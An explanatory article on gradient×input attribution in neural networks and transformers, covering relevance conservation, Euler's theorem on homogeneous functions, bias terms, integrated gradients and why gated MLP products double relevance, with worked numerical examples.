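# Gradient×input attribution and relevance conservation in transformers

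## What does gradient×input compute, and what does it mean for relevance to be conserved?

Gradient×input is an attribution method, which means it assigns credit or blame for a single output of a neural network to the network's inputs. Each input's score is its value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In some networks the scores add up exactly to the output, so each score can be read as a share of it. This property is called conservation. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, lacks this property under ordinary backpropagation, and much of the research on gradient×input concerns how to restore conservation and how useful it is.

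### Values times derivatives

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe the attribution problem in general terms in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes N numbers x₁, …, x_N and produces several outputs. The user picks one output, f(x), and an attribution method returns one number per input, representing that input's contribution to f(x). Such a number is usually called relevance when a backward pass through the network assigns it to an input or an activation (an intermediate value in the network).

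In a language model the chosen output is normally a logit. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. Suppose the probability is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of x₁ + x₂. When x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the contribution of x₁ is 0.5, the whole rise from the sigmoid's midpoint. When x₂ is also 100, the contribution of x₁ falls to 0.25, although x₁ has not changed. The contribution of x₁ measured before the sigmoid is 100 in both cases.

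The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives. Each entry, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Software such as PyTorch computes these rates by automatic differentiation. It records every operation of the forward pass, then applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. One backward pass (backpropagation) gives the derivatives for all inputs at once. An alternative is to set one input at a time to zero and rerun the network, which takes one run per input.

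Gradient×input then needs one multiplication per input:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the point (2, 1), the derivatives are 3 and −2, so the gradient×input scores are 2 · 3 = 6 and 1 · (−2) = −2. The first input raised the output by 6 and the second lowered it by 2. The scores sum to 4, which equals f(2, 1). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models routinely look at coefficient times feature value, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network.

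In a language model, though, each token enters as an embedding, a long vector of learned numbers, rather than as a single number. The token's score is the sum of the scores of its coordinates, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) writes as the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. If the 2 and the 1 above were two coordinates of one token's embedding, that token would score 4.

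### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in an input would change the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate how this differs from contribution with the model C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where C is the capital that two investments will produce in ten years. An extra dollar would return more in the second investment, whose derivative is almost ten times larger. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second supplies $10,000. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives these contributions, which rank the investments in the opposite order from the derivatives.

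*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the same difference on a photograph that a network classified as "scooter". Sensitivity scores were large on the empty street, because adding motorbike-like shapes there would have raised the network's "scooter" score. Contribution scores were concentrated on the scooter. One picture is little evidence of which method is better, but it shows that the two kinds of score can disagree without either being wrong.

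Multiplying by the input does not always turn a sensitivity into a contribution. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the derivative is 0, so gradient×input gives the only input a score of 0. In the linear example, the scores matched the output because the function was linear. For other functions the match needs justification, and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the condition for it.

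### Conservation

For the inputs, conservation means that R(x₁) + … + R(x_N) = f(x). The literature also calls this completeness or, after cooperative game theory, efficiency. "Completeness" can be confusing because it has another meaning in research on circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses. There, a circuit's completeness is the fraction of the behaviour that remains when researchers knock out the circuit, and the ideal value is 0.

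Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, has a stricter conservation requirement. It passes the output's score backward through the network, and the relevances must sum to f(x) at every layer, not only at the input. Gradient×input can also be computed at inner layers, by multiplying each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ in two steps, first h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁, then f = 2h₁ + h₂. At (2, 1) the hidden values are 1 and 2, and their scores are 2 · 1 = 2 and 1 · 2 = 2. They sum to 4, as the input scores do.

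The layer-by-layer version is more useful in practice because it shows where conservation fails. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) defines a component's conservation ratio as the summed relevance at its inputs divided by the summed relevance at its outputs. A ratio of 1 means that the component conserves relevance. If every component conserves relevance, the whole network does too. But the network's total can also be correct when individual components fail, because a ratio of 2 in one component can cancel a ratio of ½ in another.

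Conservation also leaves much undetermined about how to divide the output among the inputs. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of a bad rule that conserves relevance perfectly, which splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the linear example the terms are 6 and −2, so the rule divides the output of 4 into 3 and 1. These scores add up correctly, but the second input gets credit for raising an output that it lowered. A correct sum therefore leaves open whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model does when its inputs change.

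### Why zero is the reference point

When relevances sum to an output of 4, they divide up the distance from 0 to 4, so conservation takes zero as the output's starting point. Zero was a natural choice for Bach and colleagues because a positive f(x) in their classifiers meant that an object was present and a negative f(x) meant that it was absent, which made zero the point of greatest uncertainty. A language model's logit has no such threshold, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits does have a meaningful zero, where the two tokens are equally probable. Arora and colleagues use such differences, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents".

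Zero is also the reference for the inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that gradient×input implicitly compares the actual input with an input of all zeros. The reason is a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the function's slope at x in a straight line back to the origin:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_N · ∂f/∂x_N

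For a linear function, the approximation is exact. If we add a constant to the example, so that f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5, the output at (2, 1) becomes 9 while the scores remain 6 and −2. The scores sum to 4, which is the difference between f(2, 1) = 9 and f(0, 0) = 5. The remaining 5 comes from the constant and is not attributed to any input.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that assigning blame always involves a comparison with the absence of the cause. They suggest using zero to represent that absence, with a black image for vision models and the zero embedding for text. The black image is easy to accept, but the zero embedding is more of a convention because it normally belongs to no word.

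### Where the two methods came from

Bach and colleagues developed LRP for image classification. They wanted a human expert to be able to check a classifier's decision by seeing which pixels counted for or against a class, and by how much. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, with conservation as the central one.

Earlier work had drawn "saliency maps" from the size of the gradient at each pixel. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved these maps substantially. (Later papers, including one by Arras and colleagues, also cite earlier work by Denil and colleagues for the method.) Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient×input when all activation functions are piecewise linear and the rule includes the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds. They were proposing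 another method, DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a chosen reference input, and they compared it with gradient×input. On a network that had learned to detect two DNA patterns occurring together, DeepLIFT found both patterns, while gradient×input missed one.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat having scores that add up as a sanity check that the attribution is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when someone uses the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. If the premium is $900 and the explanation accounts for $300, the customer may fairly ask about the other $600. Ali and colleagues add a reason specific to transformers: where conservation fails inside the network, the explanation may give some components too much weight and others too little.

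### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP). Arora and colleagues write this as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾. The model then computes the logits by taking the dot product of the last token's final vector with a learned vector for each vocabulary item.

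A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a standard size, and most current models place one before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides each coordinate by √(ε + the mean of the squared coordinates), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In both cases the divisor depends on the vector being divided.

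Attention moves information between tokens. Each position k has a value vector vₖ, which is a linear projection of its token vector, and the output at position q is a weighted sum of the values, Σₖ A_qk vₖ. The attention weights A_qk are positive and sum to 1 over k. To compute them, the model projects the token vector at position q to a "query" and the one at each position k to a "key", takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies softmax. The token vectors therefore influence the output through both the values and the weights.

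An activation function is the nonlinear step inside an MLP. Without it, the MLP would be a single linear map. ReLU, the simplest, has two straight pieces that meet at zero. Many recent models instead use smooth curves such as SiLU, which multiplies its input z by σ(z), a sigmoid that rises from 0 for very negative z to 1 for very positive z.

A gated MLP computes two linear projections of its input, g and u, then passes g through an activation function and multiplies the result by u coordinate by coordinate: h = SiLU(g) · u. A final linear projection maps h back to the width of the residual stream. The coordinates of h are the MLP's neurons, and each is a product of two functions of the same input.

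### Stop-gradient

A stop-gradient keeps a value in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. PyTorch calls it detach. For y = x · x at x = 3, the output is 9 and the derivative is 6. With a stop-gradient on the second factor, the output is still 9, but backpropagation differentiates x times the constant 3, so the derivative is 3.

Ali and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the attention weights and to the divisor in LayerNorm, then compute gradient×input as usual. Arora and colleagues call the result of such changes a replacement model, meaning a network that matches the original's output on one particular input but has different derivatives. A stop-gradient can therefore change the sum of the scores without changing the output that the sum is supposed to match.

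## When do the scores sum to the output under ordinary backpropagation?

Conservation does not require a linear function. What matters is how the output responds when all the inputs grow or shrink together.

### Euler's theorem

A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying every input by the same positive number a multiplies the output by aᵏ:

f(ax) = aᵏ · f(x) for every a > 0

The function 3x₁ − 2x₂ is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. The length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²), is also homogeneous of degree one, although it is not linear. Adding a nonzero constant removes this property. For example, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 equals 9 at (2, 1), but at (4, 2) it equals 13 rather than 18.

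Euler's theorem applies to any such function at a point x where it has a derivative:

x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_N · ∂f/∂x_N = k · f(x)

The left side of the theorem is the sum of the gradient×input scores. The theorem follows from differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to a, with x held fixed. Since the derivative of each input axᵢ is xᵢ, the chain rule gives the derivative of f(ax) as Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the partial derivatives taken at the point ax. The derivative of the right side, aᵏ · f(x), is k · aᵏ⁻¹ · f(x). These derivatives are equal because the two sides of the definition are equal for every a, and setting a = 1 gives the theorem.

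With k = 1 the scores sum exactly to the output. The vector length is a quick check: at (3, 4) its derivatives are 3/5 and 4/5, so the scores are 9/5 and 16/5, and they sum to 5. With any other degree the sum is wrong by the factor k. (A product of two activations has degree two and a normalisation layer has a degree of almost zero, and both are everywhere in transformers.)

The proof uses only values of a close to 1, so f has to scale correctly only near x, not all the way down to zero. The converse also holds. If the scores of a differentiable function sum to its output at every input, then along the ray ax the output changes at the rate f(ax)/a. The only functions of a with that rate of change are multiples of a, so the function has degree one. Therefore, no architecture can conserve relevance everywhere under ordinary backpropagation unless its output grows in proportion to its input.

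### ReLU networks without biases

A linear layer without a bias is homogeneous of degree one, because W(ax) = a · Wx. ReLU is too, because multiplying z by a positive factor a doesn't change its sign, so relu(az) = a · relu(z).

Degrees multiply when one function feeds another. If h has degree m and g has degree n, then

g(h(ax)) = g(aᵐ · h(x)) = aᵐⁿ · g(h(x))

Stacking layers of degree one therefore gives a network of degree one, whatever its depth. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also preserve degree one, because adding two functions of the same degree keeps the degree. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) extends the list to leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero slope), average pooling and max pooling. Max pooling qualifies because scaling all the entries by the same positive factor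 doesn't change which one is largest.

A network with two hidden units shows the result in numbers:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(x₁ − 2x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂

At (3, 1) the hidden values are 4 and 1, and the output is 7. Both units are active, so each ReLU has slope 1. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, and with respect to x₂ it is 2 + 2 = 4. The scores are 3 · 1 = 3 and 1 · 4 = 4, which sum to 7.

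At (1, 1) the second unit is off, because 1 − 2 is negative. Near this point f = 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the scores are 2 and 2, and they sum to the output of 4. The network is linear within each region of the input space. Without biases, the linear function in each region has the form w · x with no constant term, and scaling the input by a positive number never moves it into another region.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so Euler's theorem does not cover inputs that make a hidden unit's pre-activation exactly zero. Software has to choose a slope there, and PyTorch uses 0. The scores sum to the output whatever slope s is chosen, because relu(z) = s · z holds at z = 0 for every s, but the individual scores can depend on the choice. For f = relu(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), a slope of 0 gives scores of 0 and 0, while a slope of 1 gives 1 and −1. Both pairs sum to the output, which is 0. Such inputs are rare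 enough in practice that the ambiguity seldom matters.

### What the biases account for

Adding a bias of 1 to the first hidden unit gives h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂ + 1). At (3, 1), this raises h₁ to 5 and the output to 9. Both units are still active, so the derivatives with respect to the inputs stay the same and the input scores still sum to 7. The remaining 2 is the bias's own gradient×input score, since the derivative of f with respect to the bias is 2 and 1 · 2 = 2.

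The same accounting works for any ReLU network, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove. If b₁, …, b_F are all the biases in the network, then

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

Their proof uses an old trick from linear models, treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. No layer then has a separate bias, so the network is homogeneous of degree one in the enlarged input and Euler's theorem applies. In the example, doubling x₁, x₂ and the constant input together gives h₁ = 10, h₂ = 2 and f = 18, twice the original 9. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) derive the same formula differently in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They let the biases grow in proportion to the length of the input vector, which makes the network homogeneous and leaves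 its output at x unchanged.

For 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5, the bias total equals the output on an all-zero input. In a deeper network the two can differ, because a hidden bias contributes only while its unit is active. At (−3, 1), both hidden units of the example are off, so the output and the bias total are both 0, although f(0, 0) = 2. The bias total is constant within a linear region but can change when the input crosses into another.

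This also explains why the input scores zero in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The ReLU is off there, so the bias outside it gets the full output of 1, while the bias inside it and the input both get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the input's zero as a defect, because moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret would rather credit the parameters than make the explanation depend on a chosen starting point such as x = 0. Both describe the function correctly, but Sundararajan and colleagues are explaining how the output got from 0 to 1, while Srinivas and Fleuret are explaining which terms make it up at x = 2.

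In trained networks the bias terms can be large. Batch normalisation, a layer that after training shifts and rescales each activation using stored averages, adds constants that Srinivas and Fleuret count as "implicit" biases. They found that these were often much larger than the explicit bias parameters. Etmann and colleagues took the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest rival, and compared its typical size with the typical size of the part due to the inputs. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the input part made up nearly all of the difference, until strong training for robustness pushed it below half. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, the input part grew as robustness increased. How far the input scores can be read as shares of the output therefore varies widely between these networks.

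Srinivas and Fleuret call their decomposition the full gradient. Its terms sum exactly to the output, but their similarly named FullGrad maps do not, because computing them involves taking absolute values and rescaling each layer's terms before adding them. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses the exact decomposition to break down a score of 23.7 that the image classifier VGG-16 gave to the class "gazelle".

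### Affine pieces

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call a function FullGrad-complete if its output equals the input terms plus the bias terms at every input. Three theorems then show how a network's completeness follows from that of its components.

A function is locally affine at a point if it equals Wx + b throughout some neighbourhood of that point. Its derivative is W with respect to x and the identity with respect to b, so multiplying each derivative by its variable gives Wx and b, which sum to the output. ReLU is locally affine everywhere except at zero.

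A composition of complete functions is also complete. Let y = f₁(x) and let f₂ take y as its input, where both functions are complete. The output of f₂ is the sum of the gradient×input terms for y and for the biases of f₂. Each component of y is in turn a sum of terms for x and for the biases of f₁. Substituting these sums for y splits each of its terms into several, and by the chain rule these add up to the gradient×input scores of x and the biases of f₁ in the combined network. Repeating the substitution extends the result to any number of layers. The sum of two complete functions is also complete, because derivatives add, so the result covers skip connections.

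Mehri and colleagues conclude from these theorems that classical convolutional networks are complete. Linear layers, convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation with stored averages are all affine, and the usual activation functions are piecewise linear. The conclusion does not cover the boundaries between linear regions, nor does it cover transformers, whose attention, normalisation, gating and smooth activations are not locally affine.

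Completeness in this sense is weaker than conservation over the inputs, because the bias terms may carry any part of the total. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the definition to smooth activation functions by treating the vertical intercept of the tangent at the current input as an additional, implicit bias. The terms then sum to the output for any differentiable function, because whatever the input scores leave over counts as bias by definition. The sum therefore gives no evidence about the network, and the useful quantity is the size of the leftover.

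For networks with ordinary biases, though, the identity can be checked, and it is a good test of code. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) verifies it to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the level of rounding error in double-precision arithmetic. The network must be in evaluation mode for this check, because in training mode dropout switches off a random set of units on every pass, so separate passes would compute different functions.

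### Integrated gradients

Gradient×input looks at the derivative in one place. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages it along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to the integral of f's rate of change along the line, which equals the total change, f(x) − f(x′). This holds for smooth networks and ReLU networks, with or without biases. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1, whereas gradient×input gave 0. The method takes more computation because software approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at many points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between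 20 and 300.

In a homogeneous network the integral has an exact solution. Differentiating f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x) with respect to xᵢ, and dividing by α, shows that the derivative at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the derivative at x. With a baseline of zero, the points on the line are exactly the points αx. Hesse and colleagues insert this into the definition:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

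They prove this for degrees of one or more. For k = 1, integrated gradients and gradient×input give the same scores, so one backward pass can replace hundreds. Ancona and colleagues had already noted this equality for linear models.

In the two-unit example without biases, the derivatives are 1 and 4 at every point between the origin and (3, 1), so integrated gradients, which averages them along that line, gives the same scores as gradient×input. A negative bias makes the two methods differ. With h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the output at (3, 1) is 5, but the gradient×input scores are still 3 and 4, with −2 left for the bias. The first unit is off for the first quarter of the line, until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Integrated gradients includes that quarter in its average and gives scores of 1.5 and 3.5, which sum to 5. In effect, it includes the bias's −2 in the input scores, whereas gradient×input leaves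 it out of them.

Two methods can also both produce scores that sum to the output and still disagree on the individual scores. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 elsewhere. At (4, 4) the output is 16, which gradient×input divides into 12 and 4, and integrated gradients from zero divides into 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6. Gradient×input divides it into 4.5 and 1.5, but integrated gradients divides it into 2.5 and 3.5, ranking the second input above the first. Near each of these points the function scales in proportion to its inputs, so by Euler's theorem the gradient×input scores sum to the output. The function's derivatives change at (1, 1), on the path from the origin, which affects only integrated gradients.

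Srinivas and Fleuret find the reversal counter-intuitive because the same linear formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at both points. They also prove that some such compromise is unavoidable, because no method that scores only the inputs can in general both determine the output and depend only on the linear piece in which the input lies. A linear function of N inputs has N slopes and a constant, and N scores cannot represent all N + 1 numbers. Bias-free ReLU networks avoid this problem because their linear pieces have no constants.

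### What Hesse and colleagues gained and lost by removing the biases

If only biases prevent a ReLU network's scores from summing to its output, one can train the network without them. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers this way on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50 designed to work without normalisation layers. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. It also gives the average difference between gradient×input and integrated gradients, relative to the size of the integrated-gradients score.

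| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues had expected a larger drop, since earlier work had described biases as important for performance, and they conjecture that the networks learn some substitute. The two attribution methods gave very different scores with biases but agreed almost perfectly without them. The small remaining difference comes from approximating the integral.

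The main gain is speed, which matters most when the scores are used in training. Some researchers add a penalty to the training objective to reduce the model's reliance on unwanted features, which requires computing new attributions at every step. Hesse and colleagues tested this on medical survey data, using a small network to predict whether a person would still be alive ten years later. They trained it on many random samples of 100 people and penalised attributions that were spread over too many features. Gradient×input without biases led to better predictions than the other methods that need only one gradient. Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over randomly drawn baselines, needed about 32 baselines to match it and did slightly better with more. On ResNet-50, computing attributions with 32 baselines took about 130 times as long.

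They also tested the scores by blurring the least important pixels of an image first and measuring how well the correct class kept its logit. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient×input and integrated gradients both scored 7.38, against 3.81 for a random ranking. This tie was expected because the two methods compute the same values on that network. Their results do not include gradient×input on the ordinary AlexNet, so the experiment does not show how much removing the biases improved the method.

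Homogeneity also affected the classifier's accuracy on low-contrast images. Multiplying an image by a positive factor below 1 lowers its contrast. In a bias-free network, this multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same and accuracy does not fall. The ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy on such images.

Removing biases has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. A network without biases must output 0 for an all-zero input, even when that is the wrong answer. The explanation is also tied to a zero baseline, and features with values close to zero tend to get low scores even where they matter. Hesse and colleagues advise checking for each model whether it can do without biases. Removing biases is also of limited use for understanding an existing model, because retraining without them produces a different model, and the scores that sum to the output describe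 that new model.

### Testing one component at a time

Euler's theorem applies to a whole network, but the chain rule lets us apply it to a single component. Let a component take inputs xᵢ and produce outputs yⱼ, with the rest of the network computing f from the yⱼ. The chain rule links the derivatives on the two sides:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (∂f/∂yⱼ)

Multiply both sides by xᵢ and, since relevance is value times derivative, replace ∂f/∂yⱼ with R(yⱼ)/yⱼ. The result is the layer-wise relevance equation, which Ali and colleagues use to analyse transformers:

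R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

Ordinary backpropagation thus acts as a rule for passing relevance backward, where the factor in front of R(yⱼ) is the share that goes to xᵢ. In the two-unit example without biases, h₁ = 4 has relevance 4 · 2 = 8 and h₂ = 1 has relevance 1 · (−1) = −1. From h₁, x₁ receives ¾ · 8 = 6 and x₂ receives ¼ · 8 = 2. From h₂, x₁ receives 3 · (−1) = −3 and x₂ receives −2 · (−1) = 2. The totals are 6 − 3 = 3 for x₁ and 2 + 2 = 4 for x₂, the same scores as before. Shares can be negative or larger than 1, as they are for h₂, but they add up to 1 for each hidden unit.

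With the bias of 1 restored, h₁ is 5 and its relevance is 10. The shares of x₁ and x₂ are now 3/5 and 1/5, so the equation gives a loss of 2 of the 10 units at h₁, where the bias is. The hidden layer's relevance totals 10 − 1 = 9 and the inputs' relevance totals 7, so the layer's conservation ratio is 7/9.

Ali and colleagues set 0/0 to 0 in the equation to cover outputs yⱼ that are exactly zero. This convention can change individual scores. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), gradient×input gives 1 and −1, but the equation gives 0 and 0. Computing the relevances directly as value times derivative avoids the division. An activation can also feed several components, as every vector in a transformer's residual stream does. Its derivative is then the sum of the derivatives along each branch, so its relevance is also a sum, and a test of one component must count only the part that arrives through that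 component.

Adding up the equation over all the inputs gives the test itself:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) · (Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) / yⱼ

The expression in brackets is the sum in Euler's theorem, applied to yⱼ alone. If the component is homogeneous of degree k, the bracket equals k · yⱼ, so the relevance at the inputs is k times the relevance at the outputs. The component's conservation ratio is therefore k, whatever the rest of the network computes.

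## Why does a product of two activations count twice?

Scaling both factors of a product by c scales the product by c², so a product of two activations is homogeneous of degree two. Gradient×input therefore gives the two inputs together twice the relevance of the output. Gated MLPs contain thousands of these products in every layer, so the error compounds in a deep model.

### One product

For f = uv at u = 3 and v = 4, the output is 12. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the score of u is 3 · 4 = 12 and the score of v is 4 · 3 = 12. Each factor gets the value of the whole product, so the scores sum to 2uv = 24.

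Each score is correct on its own. The derivative with respect to u holds v fixed at 4, and 4u is linear, so the output would drop by exactly 12 if u fell to 0. It would also drop by 12 if v fell to 0. If both fell to 0, the output would still drop by 12, not 24. The two scores count the same 12 units, so they can't both be shares of the output.

The overcount grows with the number of factors. In a product of N factors, the derivative with respect to one factor is the product of the others, so each factor's score equals the whole product and the scores sum to N times the output. This also follows from Euler's theorem, because the product is homogeneous of degree N. In a square, both factors are the same activation x. The derivative of x² is 2x, so x gets a score of 2x², twice the output.

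In a network, the factors are themselves functions of the input. Let f(x) = p(x) · q(x). By the product rule,

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = q · (xᵢ · ∂p/∂xᵢ) + p · (xᵢ · ∂q/∂xᵢ)

When we sum over all inputs, the right side becomes qp + pq = 2f if the scores of p sum to p and the scores of q sum to q. Mehri and colleagues prove the same result for factors with biases, as long as the sum includes the biases' scores. For example, (2x + 1) · x equals 3 at x = 1. Its derivative with respect to x is 4x + 1 = 5, so the input's score is 5. The derivative with respect to the bias of 1 is x = 1, so the bias's score is 1. The total is 6, twice the output.

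The factor is exactly two when both p and q conserve relevance. If the scores of p sum to c₁ · p and those of q to c₂ · q, the same calculation gives a total of (c₁ + c₂) · f. An error in either factor therefore carries over into the product.

### The gated MLP

A neuron in a gated MLP computes SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are linear projections of the input. Because SiLU(g) = σ(g) · g, this is a product of three factors: the sigmoid σ(g), g and u. Arora and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to σ(g), so it acts as a constant multiplier s. The result, s · g · u, is still a product of two functions of the input.

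For all the neurons together, they write the hidden activations as

h(x) = s ⊙ W_gate x ⊙ W_up x

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and W_gate and W_up are the matrices that produce g and u. The product rule gives the derivative

∂h/∂x = diag(s) · [diag(W_up x) · W_gate + diag(W_gate x) · W_up]

Here diag(v) is the matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal, so multiplying by it has the same effect as ⊙. The term ending in W_gate is the effect of changing g while u stays fixed, and the term ending in W_up is the effect of changing u while g stays fixed. Multiplying the derivative by x gives

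(∂h/∂x) · x = s ⊙ (W_up x ⊙ W_gate x + W_gate x ⊙ W_up x) = 2h(x)

Arora and colleagues also derive the factor of two from Euler's theorem. Multiplying x by a multiplies both projections by a and leaves s unchanged, so it multiplies h by a². The final projection back to the residual stream is linear, so it preserves the factor of two.

A single neuron with two inputs illustrates the doubling. Suppose h = s·g·u, where g = x₁ + x₂, u = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and s is held constant. At (2, 1), g is 3 and u is 1, so h = 3s. Differentiating through g with u fixed gives x₁ a score of 2s and x₂ a score of s, which sum to 3s. Differentiating through u with g fixed gives 12s and −9s, which also sum to 3s. Each projection distributes the neuron's full value among the inputs, and gradient×input adds the two sets of scores, giving 14s and −8s. Their sum is 6s, twice the neuron's value.

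(Without the stop-gradient on σ(g), the neuron is no longer homogeneous, and the factor varies with g.)

### Doubling in a deep network

If gradient×input doubled every score, the ranking of the inputs would stay the same and the user could divide by two. A stack of L gated MLPs without residual connections would be almost as easy to correct, because every route from input to output would pass through all L products, making every score too large by the same factor, 2^L.

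A transformer has residual connections, so a signal can pass through an MLP or go around it. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path's term is the product of the derivatives along it. A gated MLP doubles the terms of the paths that go through it and leaves the others unchanged. Gradient×input therefore counts a path 2^m times if it goes through m gated MLPs.

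We can see the effect in a network with one input and two blocks, each of which adds a multiple of a square to its input:

x₁ = x + 0.5x², f = x₁ + 0.4x₁²

At x = 1, x₁ is 1.5 and the output is 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 1 + 0.8x₁ = 2.2, and the derivative of x₁ with respect to x is 1 + x = 2. Gradient×input therefore gives 2.2 · 2 · 1 = 4.4.

To find each path's true share, we can follow the values forward. Of the 1.5 in x₁, 1 went around the first block and 0.5 came through it. The second block passes these amounts on unchanged and adds 0.9. Dividing the 0.9 in the same 2-to-1 proportion assigns 0.6 to the part that went around the first block and 0.3 to the part that came through it. (The two factors of x₁² are the same number, so the question of which factor deserves more credit does not arise here.)

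| Path | Products on the path | True share | Term in gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around both blocks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Through the first block only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Through the second block only | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Through both blocks | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The path through both blocks contributes least to the output, yet it ties for the largest term in gradient×input. Rescaling at the end can't fix this. Multiplying every term by 2.4/4.4 would correct the total, but it would give the path around both blocks about 0.55 instead of 1, and the path through both about 0.65 instead of 0.3.

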